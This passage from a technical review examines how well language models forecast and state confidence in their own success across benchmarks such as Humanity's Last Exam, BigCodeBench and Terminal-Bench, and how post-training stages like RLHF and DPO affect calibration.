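The study also scores the models' declarations rather than their ability to solve the problems. If GPT-4o could have solved most of the altered problems it turned down, it was underconfident on them, and its confidence in the originals may have been justified. Taken at face value, the results show that the models became less confident when a problem looked less familiar, so they are poor support for the idea that novelty itself produces overconfidence, even though Kale presents the study as evidence of inflated self-knowledge.

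### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The most widely cited evidence of overconfidence on unfamiliar material comes from a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The model reasons, answers and gives a confidence from 0% to 100% in the same response, so this is after-answer confidence and only indirect evidence about forecasts. The score is a root-mean-square calibration error, which *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of research-level proofs that uses the same measure, writes as

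$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr)^2}.$$

It resembles ECE but squares the gaps, which gives large ones more weight, so it is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. Overconfidence can't exceed the ECE, so a model's average stated confidence can't exceed the sum of its accuracy and its calibration error. If that sum stays the same while the error falls, rising accuracy could account for the whole improvement.

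In the next table, the figures down to GPT-5 come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal version of the exam's paper, by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and outside contributors. The two unnamed models are the most accurate on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard after its September 2026 update. The remaining figures come from the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduced the leaderboard in May 2026. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

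| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Upper limit on mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 91.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 | 92.6 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | 8.5 | 73 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 | 93.6 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 75.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83.2 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 90.6 |
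| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97.4 |
| Second on the leaderboard | 46.5 | 20 | 66.5 |
| First on the leaderboard | 54.8 | 39 | 93.8 |

Rising accuracy could account for most of the improvement. The five models from the exam's release, GPT-4o to DeepSeek R1, average 5.6% accuracy and 83% calibration error. The ten most accurate entries on the September 2026 leaderboard that have a published calibration error average 42% accuracy and 44% calibration error. Accuracy rose by 37 percentage points and calibration error fell by 39, close to what we would expect if models had stayed equally confident and got more questions right. The comparison is rough, because the upper limit on average confidence may lie further above the true average for some models than for others, so confidence could have fallen more than these figures suggest.

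The second model on the leaderboard is an exception. It is as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its calibration error is 20% instead of 51%, and its average confidence can't have been above 66.5%. An earlier model, in Scale AI's August 2025 version of the leaderboard, also avoided very high average confidence. Its calibration error was 34% and its accuracy only 20.3%, so its average confidence was at most 54%. Differences in calibration error between models of similar accuracy are therefore as large as the average improvement over the exam's whole history. Even a low calibration error doesn't measure discrimination. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model could get every question wrong, state 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error.

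The way the exam's questions were selected makes models look more overconfident. A question was included only if the leading models of the time failed it (or, if it was multiple-choice, did no better than chance on average). Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them wrong. If a test keeps only those 200, the model has 80% confidence and 0% accuracy on the test. Later models weren't used to select the questions, so the effect is weaker for them, and they would look less overconfident even if their self-assessment were no better. Wrong answer keys also make models look more overconfident. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, according to an earlier version of the Wikipedia article.

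### Separating novelty from difficulty

Hard questions produce overconfidence in any forecaster whose stated probabilities cover too narrow a range, whether or not the questions are new. Let $q$ be the true chance of success on a task, and suppose the forecaster states

$$p = a + bq, \qquad 0 < b < 1.$$

Its overconfidence on that task is

$$p - q = a - (1-b)\,q,$$

which grows as the task gets harder. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.3$, every forecast lies between 60% and 90%. The forecaster is slightly underconfident on tasks it passes 95% of the time, overconfident by 25 percentage points on tasks it passes half the time, and overconfident by 53 points on tasks it passes 10% of the time. Its ranking of the tasks is perfect throughout. Psychologists know this pattern in people as the hard–easy effect.

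New benchmarks tend to be harder than old ones, because their builders remove tasks that models can already do. We would therefore expect overconfidence on a new benchmark from difficulty alone, and difficulty could also explain why overconfidence grows on a harder version of a test of command-line tasks. Models can also underestimate their success on unfamiliar questions, as happened with P(IK) on LAMBADA. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which scores fifteen models' confidence in their answers, includes questions meant to be unknowable. Models treated their answers to these as guesses and reported 25% confidence, even when they were right far more often than that.

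A better test would hold difficulty fixed and vary only familiarity. Researchers would have the model attempt familiar and unfamiliar tasks perhaps 20 times each. The unfamiliar tasks could be problems written after the model's training data ends or set in an invented notation. Researchers would then pair familiar and unfamiliar tasks with the same success rate and ask the model for a forecast on each, without letting it solve the task first. If the average forecast on pairs with a 60% success rate were 70% for the familiar tasks and 85% for the unfamiliar ones, difficulty couldn't explain the 15-point difference. If both averages were 70%, unfamiliarity would have added no overconfidence. Running the test on models of several sizes trained the same way would show whether the extra overconfidence grows or shrinks with scale.

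If tasks are paired using only 20 attempts, some hard ones will look easier than they are by luck, and more of these will be unfamiliar tasks if unfamiliar tasks are harder on average. Researchers should therefore select the pairs using one batch of attempts and score the forecasts against a fresh batch. They should also match tasks on the model's own success rate, which outside measures of difficulty can only partly replace. *GRACE* (2025), for example, compares models with human quiz teams on questions whose clues become steadily easier, and penalises a model more for being confidently wrong while people are still unsure. But a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model.

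None of these studies ran such a test. Kadavath and colleagues had success rates from 30 attempts per question, so they could have compared trivia and programming questions of equal difficulty, but they compared whole tasks. Kale came closest, trying to keep the altered problems as hard as the originals. But the study lacks success rates, which repeated, graded attempts at both versions would have supplied.

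## Comparisons across released model families

Most recent tests of whether models can predict their success before attempting a task use models that companies have released, and some involve realistic work such as configuring a server from the command line. A new release usually changes size, data and post-training together, so a trend within a family can show that newer models forecast better, but not which change caused the improvement.

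Families also contain few models. If three models' scores differ only by chance, they will rise steadily with size one time in six and fall steadily one time in six, so a third of such families would appear to have a trend.

### Forecasts on single coding tasks

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues published a test of Llama, GPT and Claude models on the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench. They showed each model a task, told it not to solve the task, and asked only for its percentage chance of success in a single attempt. They also warned the model that predicting success and then failing would have very serious consequences. In a separate prompt, they had the model attempt the task. They turned off hidden reasoning throughout.

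Despite the warning, every model overestimated how many tasks it would pass, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks the tasks, tended to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend on either measure, but several of them had a higher AUROC than most Claude models.

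Some of the fall in overconfidence may reflect better performance. BigCodeBench is one of the four benchmarks in the capability score that Barkan and colleagues used to order the models, so a model that passes more BigCodeBench tasks also ranks as more capable. If its average forecast stays the same, its overconfidence falls. The AUROC trend is better evidence that Claude models' forecasts improved, though it could also partly reflect changes in the spread of difficulty or in how many different percentages each model uses.

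The results also come from models run without the hidden reasoning that many people now use for programming. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025.

### Learning from a record of successes and failures

A model might forecast better after seeing how it performs. To test this, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine of their $1 work contracts in a row, keeping the earlier offers, decisions, code and results in the prompt. They drew the tasks from 271 that all the models in their original line-up had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. The 512 trials covered every possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable tasks across the nine contracts, so the model could complete half of the contracts overall. Accepting every contract, or none, would earn nothing on average.

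All the models remained overconfident after eight contracts. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero, although the prompt explicitly said that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat and its acceptance rate much more, reaching the ideal rate of 50% by the fifth contract. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than every Sonnet model.

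The increase in profit came mainly from accepting fewer contracts, since AUROC rose only slightly. Suppose a model is offered 100 contracts and can complete 50 of them. If it accepts them all, it earns $50 and loses $50. If it accepts only the 50 it rates highest and can complete 30 of those, it earns $30 and loses $20. The $10 profit comes from using a ranking the model already had.

Barkan and colleagues also found that each model's decisions closely followed its stated probabilities. Comparing the stated probability with a cut-off that varied with the model's profit up to that point correctly predicted nearly all its decisions. This suggests that poor decisions came from inflated forecasts rather than from a failure to act on them. But each model wrote its probability and its decision in the same short reply, so it may have chosen a decision to fit the number it had just written.

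The selection of tasks also makes this experiment a limited test of self-knowledge. The original models either all passed or all failed each task, so a model could have done well just by predicting which tasks are generally hard.

### A large model and two small ones at the command line

In October 2026, Suvarna and colleagues tested models' forecasts on longer tasks, in which an agent types commands and reads the output until, for example, a service runs correctly. They compared GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion for each token, with two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B further trained for terminal work. They used TBLite, which has 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89.

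Each model estimated its probability of success from the task description alone, without access to the terminal. The researchers averaged five forecasts per task and compared the average with the results of up to 32 attempts. In the table, the mean forecast equals the success rate plus the overconfidence.

| Test | Model | Success rate (%) | Overconfidence (points) | Mean forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
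| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0 | 38 | 80 |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55.1 | 22 | 77 |
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 72.8 | 13 | 86 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6 | 41 | 63 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 31.5 | 24 | 56 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62.3 | 15 | 77 |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident because it passed more tasks, not because it gave lower forecasts. On TBLite, its mean forecast was 6 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its success rate was 31 points higher, so its overconfidence was 25 points lower. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, its mean forecast was 15 points higher and its success rate was 41 points higher.

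Overconfidence can change a great deal without a change in model size, as the two small models show. On TBLite, Tmax-9B was 16 points less overconfident than Qwen3.5-9B, and 13 of those points came from passing more tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it was 17 points less overconfident, and about 10 of those points came from passing more tasks and 7 from lower forecasts.

Suvarna and colleagues also report Brier scores on TBLite of 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. The large model scored best, but each score is almost exactly what the model would have got by giving its mean forecast for every task. For GLM-5.2, the squared overconfidence plus the uncertainty term comes to $0.13^2 + 0.728 \times 0.272 = 0.21$. The same calculation gives 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.39 for Qwen3.5-9B. The models varied their forecasts from task to task, but errors in the forecasts cancelled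 out any useful information this added. Each model would have scored better, at 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24 respectively, by always forecasting its own success rate. Without AUROCs, we can't tell whether GLM-5.2 was any better at ranking the tasks.

Two tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 show how uneven the forecasts were. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance on one task and solved it once in 32 attempts, so its low forecast was sensible. On the other, it forecast 88% and never solved it. GLM-5.2 also forecast 88% on that task and solved it 26 times out of 32.

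All three models' mean forecasts were too high on both tests, but the models lowered them by nearly the right amount for the harder test, based on its task descriptions. From TBLite to the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2's success rate fell by about 10 points and its mean forecast by 8 or 9. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by 24 points and its mean forecast by 22, while Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell by 20 points and its mean forecast by 17.

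### Ranking questions in different subjects

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared seven models' forecasts of success before answering with their confidence after answering. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the questions came from nine datasets covering facts, logic and mathematics. The open models had at most 32 tokens to state their confidence, which left little room to work out an answer first.

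Kale balanced the test sets so that neither correct nor incorrect answers made up more than 65% of the total. This keeps differences in accuracy fairly small, but it distorts calibration, much as the selection of questions does on Humanity's Last Exam. A perfectly calibrated model that forecasts 90% on every question would appear overconfident by 25 points after balancing cut its success rate to 65%. This effect is largest for the most accurate models, so the ECEs are poorly suited to comparing a frontier model with a small one.

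AUROC doesn't have this problem, as long as the successes or failures removed were chosen at random. The table shows AUROC before and after answering.

| Model | Facts, before | Facts, after | Logic, before | Logic, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
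| Qwen3 7B | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models forecast their own success better. The average AUROC of forecasts made before answering, across the three subjects, rose from 0.55 at 7 billion parameters to 0.61 at 14 billion and 0.64 at 32 billion. The two frontier models averaged about the same as Qwen3 32B, with 0.66 for GPT-5.4 and 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both made better forecasts than Qwen3 32B on logic, but GPT-5.4's were worse on facts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's were no better than chance on mathematics.

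The AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's forecasts before answering ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 across subjects, a wider range than the gap between almost any two models in a single subject. A study that tests only mathematics could therefore rank the models very differently from one that tests only logic.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 couldn't tell in advance which mathematics problems it would fail, but after working through them its AUROC was 0.79. This may be because strong models fail mostly through occasional slips, which are hard to foresee from the question but may be visible in the working. Answering raised AUROC in 20 of the 21 comparisons, but the median change was only 0.04.

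### When ranking and calibration disagree

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for a "feeling of knowing" between 0 and 1 before each of 100 problems in text, code and images. The prompt forbade calculation and partial answers. The table shows how well these forecasts did, with ranges where only a model's grade is available.

| Model | AUROC | ECE |
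|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.818 | 0.465 |
| Trinity | 0.813 | 0.584 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.764 | 0.495 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.751 | 0.369 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.718 | 0.165 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.661 | 0.158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | at least 0.60 | 0.132 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.541 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.534 | 0.466 |

Which model forecasts best depends on which of the two measures is used. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest AUROC, but its forecasts were far from its actual success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ECEs, though at least four models from other developers ranked the problems better than Opus did. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the second-highest ECE, so the Claude family isn't consistently well calibrated.

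Accuracy probably explains much of the variation in ECE. Four of the models have a published accuracy on these problems: 4% for Trinity, 27% for MiniMax M2.7, 42% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. As accuracy rises across these four, ECE falls from 0.584 to 0.132. A model's mean forecast can be no higher than its accuracy plus its ECE, and for these four that limit is between 58% and 71%. The models may have given similar forecasts on average even though they solved very different numbers of problems.

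The test is also small, with one hundred problems. Trinity solved only four of them, so its AUROC of 0.813 depends on where those four fell in the ranking and has a standard error of about 0.13.

Cao and colleagues found that models didn't consistently reason for longer on problems where they had little confidence. They therefore built a controller that uses the model's forecast of its own success and its confidence after answering to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 should try again. On 1,859 benchmark questions, the full system raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%. It is less clear whether the forecast contributed to this gain. In a test on 100 questions, the controller scored 47% with both signals, 45% with only confidence after answering and 42% with only the forecast, against 44% for a single attempt. The confidence intervals extend about 10 points either side of these scores, so none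 of the differences is reliable.

### Answering or delegating

When a model states its probability of success, it may partly be giving a number that sounds plausible. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests models without asking for a probability. In its Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's correct answers. The prompt includes earlier rounds that show how often the teammate is right. A model that can foresee its failures should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

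Ackerman tested 17 models released since early 2024 on difficult science questions from GPQA and factual questions from SimpleQA, using a multiple-choice and a short-answer version of each. He first recorded which questions each model got right without a teammate. He then calculated the correlation between getting a question right and choosing to answer it in the game, adjusting for visible signs of difficulty such as subject and length. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect choices, and 0 would mean that, apart from those signs, the choices were unrelated to the model's ability.

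The highest score for any model on any set of questions was 0.3. More recent and capable models tended to score higher, and this trend was statistically significant on three of the four sets and nearly significant on the fourth. This is some evidence that models' forecasts of their own success have improved across releases, but from a low starting point.

The multiple-choice version may be flawed because the model chooses between the answer letters and delegation in a single step. A strong preference for one letter could stop the model from delegating, even if it never separately judged its chance of success. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and found that models could still succeed.

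Models also relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at these. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough to beat both its own accuracy and its teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

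A model can rank questions well by its chance of answering them correctly and still do badly by delegating too often or too rarely. In 15 of 16 tests, OpenAI's models were significantly too inclined to answer rather than delegate. A preliminary report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know...?*, measures this tendency separately from the ability to rank questions. It found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. Claude models did better than their general capability would suggest, and Gemini models did worse. GPT-4.1 also did worse than the older GPT-4o. These differences between companies suggest that post-training matters as well as scale, though the comparison can't identify which part of post-training is responsible.

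Willingness to answer can also change between successive releases. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Claude Mythos 5 when neither can look anything up. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net accuracy score is slightly lower. If that score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, the newer model got slightly fewer than half of the extra questions right. It has a lower threshold for answering, but we can't tell from these results whether it has become better or worse at predicting which answers will be right.

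### Three families with three trends

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 questions across six tasks. In five of the tasks, the model answered first and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer, so the main results concern confidence after answering. The score is the share of wrong answers the model withdrew minus the share of right answers it withdrew. A model that keeps all its answers or withdraws all of them scores zero.

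One task of 90 questions was designed to measure how well confidence matches accuracy. Scores on it fell with size in the Qwen family, rose in the GPT-5.4 family and stayed flat in the Gemma family. Cacioli concludes that no single scaling law applies to all models. The table also gives each model's average over the five tasks, where available.

| Model | Confidence task (points) | Average of five tasks (points) |
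|---|---|---|
| Qwen 80B Instruct | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 235B Instruct | 21.8 | 23.1 |
| Qwen Coder 480B | 11.2 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.4 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Gemma 1B | 18.3 | – |
| Gemma 12B | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 27B | 16.7 | 10.9 |

The two columns show the same trend only for the GPT-5.4 family, where scores rise in both. The largest Qwen model has the family's lowest score on the confidence task but its highest average. It is also a coding model, so it differs from the rest of the family in training as well as size. Gemma's scores are flat on the confidence task, but its average falls by almost half between 12 and 27 billion parameters.

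Chance could account for much of this. If the scores within each family were in random order, at least two of the three families would show a steady rise or fall about a quarter of the time. Each model also answered each question only once. If a model gets 20 of the 90 questions wrong and withdraws 30% of those answers, the standard error of that percentage is about 10 points, nearly as large as the 10.6-point rise from GPT-5.4 nano to GPT-5.4.

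Scores for accurate models are even less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, 39.4 points, helped by a score of 93 on a task about comparing numbers. But it got 86 of those 88 questions right, so the score depends on its withdrawal of two wrong answers. Without that task, its average would be 26. Cacioli reports a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and self-monitoring, which suggests that they are almost unrelated, although he describes their rankings as largely inverted.

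In the sixth task, the model had to choose between answering directly for full credit if correct, asking for a hint and earning at most half credit, and declining for a quarter credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each answered 71 of the 72 questions directly. Cacioli takes this as a sign that they can recognise their errors afterwards but don't adjust their behaviour in advance.

The scores suggest a simpler explanation, that answering nearly every question directly was close to the best policy. A hint earns at most half credit, so a model should answer directly whenever its chance of success is above one half. Judging by total scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on about 92% of the questions it answered directly, and GPT-5.4 on about 84%. A perfect forecaster in Claude Sonnet 4.6's place would have asked for a hint on only about six more questions, too few to distinguish good forecasting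 from ordinary confidence.

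## Before and after instruction tuning and preference training

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the calibration of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on medical licensing questions. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but much else changed between the two models, so the difference could have other causes.

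A better design tests one model immediately before and after a stage of training. Both versions have the same architecture, size and pretraining, so the training stage is the likely cause of any large difference.

Comparing a model before and after a training stage still has some problems. The stage may change accuracy, which can by itself change calibration error. The two versions may also need different prompts, since a base model continues a document while a chat model is trained to respond in a conversation. Developers often publish only the first and last versions, so a comparison can show that post-training had an effect but not which part of it caused the effect.

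### Two early results

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined versions of their main experiments' base models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The probabilities these models gave to answer options looked very badly calibrated. The researchers weren't surprised, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. But applying the same correction on three different tests removed most of the error.

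OpenAI reported a similar change in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, the ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after. The report's plots use the model's probability for each of the options A to D, not only for the most probable one.

An ECE of 0.074 understates the problem for a user who sees only the preferred answer. The four probabilities add up to 1 and one option is correct, so both the average probability and the average success rate are 25%. Too much confidence in one option must be balanced by too little in the others. If the ECE covers all four options and only the preferred one is overrated, that option is overconfident by about 15 percentage points on average, twice the ECE.

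Both results concern token probabilities for a given set of answers. Neither comparison separates the effects of instruction tuning and preference training, and neither measures the models' stated confidence.

### What a temperature of 2.5 changes

The correction that Kadavath and colleagues used is called temperature scaling. It raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

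$$\tilde{p}_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 95% and "False" 5%, odds of 19 to 1. With $T = 2.5$, the odds become $19^{0.4}$, or about 3.2 to 1, and the probability of "True" falls to 76%. If the model is right on 76% of the questions where it originally gave 95%, the corrected probability matches its accuracy on those questions.

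| Original probability of the preferred option | 99% | 95% | 80% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at a temperature of 2.5 | 86% | 76% | 64% | 54% |

With two options, the correction never changes which one has the higher probability. As with Platt scaling, a higher original probability always gives a higher corrected one, so the questions keep the same order and the AUROC doesn't change.

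When questions have more than two options, the correction can change how they rank by the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives its preferred option 70% on one question and divides the rest equally among three others. On a second question, it gives 60% to one option and 40% to the other. The correction lowers the 70% to 42% but the 60% only to 54%.

A single temperature worked on three tests, which suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the base model's preferences rather than reordering them. Kadavath and colleagues mention a similar result for gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. They also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

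If two answers have exactly the same confidence score, such as 100%, rescaling that score can't show which is more likely to be right. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini's raw confidence was 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o's was 1.0 on 22.7%. Even so, after recalibration, GPT-4o's expected calibration error was at most 4.8% on every benchmark tested.

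### Which stage did the damage

To separate the effects of the training stages, Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral 7B as a base model, after instruction tuning, and after instruction tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). Measured by answer agreement, the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated, while the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, so preference training caused the miscalibration in this lineage.

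The result fits the theoretical prediction that DPO can break calibration while instruction tuning preserves it. But it comes from one small model, and a different preference dataset or weaker DPO training might have harmed calibration less.

Instruction tuning sometimes worsens calibration, though. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared vision-language models before and after fine-tuning and found no consistent change in calibration. On SEED-Bench, a test of questions about images, ECE rose from 0.075 to 0.105 for LLaVA-7B and from 0.101 to 0.139 for LLaVA-13B, but stayed at about 0.07 for Qwen-VL. Accuracy rose by 11 to 27 percentage points. LLaVA-13B's accuracy rose by 20 points but its average confidence rose by 43, so it went from 8 points underconfident to 14 points overconfident.

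### Do reward models favour confident wording?

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed a cause for overconfidence in the numerical confidence ratings that models write. If the reward model used in RLHF gives higher scores to responses that express high confidence, training will favour high ratings whether or not the answers are right.

They tested this on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then attached random scores to the responses. One test compared two copies of the same response, one with a score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when the response was the worse of the original pair. When the worse response had the high score and the better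 response had the low one, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than without scores.

The preference for high scores matters most for bad responses, since a good response may deserve high confidence. But the worse response in a pair may be factually correct and only less helpful or badly written.

A bias in the reward model doesn't prove that training passes it on to the language model. Leng and colleagues' first evidence that it does came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test on which models rated their confidence after answering. Models trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm for RLHF) or DPO gave mostly high ratings, while their instruction-tuned predecessors gave a wider range.

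The main experiment by Leng and colleagues allows a more direct test. They trained Llama 3 8B with PPO in several ways, starting each time from the same instruction-tuned model. Ordinary PPO used prompts that never asked the model for its confidence. In a second version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for it, and the ordinary reward model scored the replies. A third version used the same prompts but a corrected reward model, which they had trained to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones.

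The table gives averages over six datasets, calculated from the results for questions answered without written reasoning. As before, average confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE.

| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | ECE | Upper limit on mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 51.5% | 0.426 | 94.1% | 0.551 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 95.2% | 0.545 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 53.8% | 0.459 | 99.7% | 0.506 |
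| The same, with the corrected reward model | 54.4% | 0.375 | 91.9% | 0.556 |

The model was already very overconfident before PPO. Ordinary PPO had little effect on average, and the slight drop in ECE came with higher accuracy. For Llama, PPO lowered ECE in 9 of 12 settings, counting the tests with written reasoning, although Leng and colleagues say in summary that PPO worsens calibration. For Mistral 7B without written reasoning, PPO raised ECE on five of the six datasets, but never by more than 0.017.

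The effect was clearest when the training prompts asked for confidence and the ordinary reward model scored the replies. Llama's ECE then rose to 0.459 and its AUROC fell almost to chance. Accuracy and ECE summed to nearly 100%, as we would expect from a model that almost always states full confidence. Correcting only the reward model lowered ECE to 0.375, with the same prompts and similar accuracy. This is good evidence that reward-model bias can cause overconfidence, but mainly when the model states its confidence during training.

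The same correction lowered Mistral's ECE from 0.411 to 0.327 and its AUROC from 0.536 to 0.516. Mistral's average confidence was closer to its accuracy, but its confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Instead of a separate reward model, DPO has an implicit one, which scores a response by how much more likely it has become than under the starting model. Leng and colleagues found the same preference for high confidence scores in a DPO-trained model. But DPO hardly changed the stated confidence of a different Mistral 7B model they tested. Averaged over 12 settings, ECE went from 0.369 to 0.362 and AUROC from 0.560 to 0.558. DPO did damage answer agreement in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiment. That model came from another lineage, so the contrast isn't controlled, but it does show that damage to one kind of confidence need not appear in another.

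### Stated confidence in chat models

A year earlier, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had reached a more hopeful conclusion about stated confidence in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They showed that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's token probabilities, then asked whether chat models would be better calibrated if they wrote their confidence as a number. They tested five models on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA.

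Many commercial models didn't reveal their token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated the probability of each answer from ten samples. They therefore compared stated confidence with agreement among the sampled answers, although people often describe this as a comparison with token probabilities. They asked the models either for an answer and its probability in the same reply, or for four possible answers with a probability for each, from which they used the answer with the highest probability. The table shows the average ECE over the three datasets.

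| Model | Answer agreement | Stated, one answer | Stated, four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 |
| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 |
| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 |

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset when the model gave one answer, and in 14 when it gave four. Tian and colleagues tried asking for several answers because considering alternatives reduces overconfidence in people. Having the model write out its reasoning first didn't help.

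Lower ECE didn't always mean better discrimination. Tian and colleagues also measured how accuracy improves when a model answers only the questions on which it is most confident. On this measure, stated confidence with one answer scored higher than agreement for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA (0.622 against 0.462), but lower for Llama 2 on TriviaQA (0.793 against 0.865). The measure also rises with overall accuracy, and the two methods don't always return the same answer, so the gaps don't come from confidence alone.

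Stated confidence was still better calibrated than agreement among samples after temperature scaling. For GPT-4, scaling lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.247 to 0.189 for agreement and from 0.192 to 0.093 for stated confidence with one answer. One likely reason is that all ten samples often give the same answer. Temperature scaling can't lower the resulting 100% agreement, because the other answers have an estimated probability of zero, but it can lower a stated confidence of 95%.

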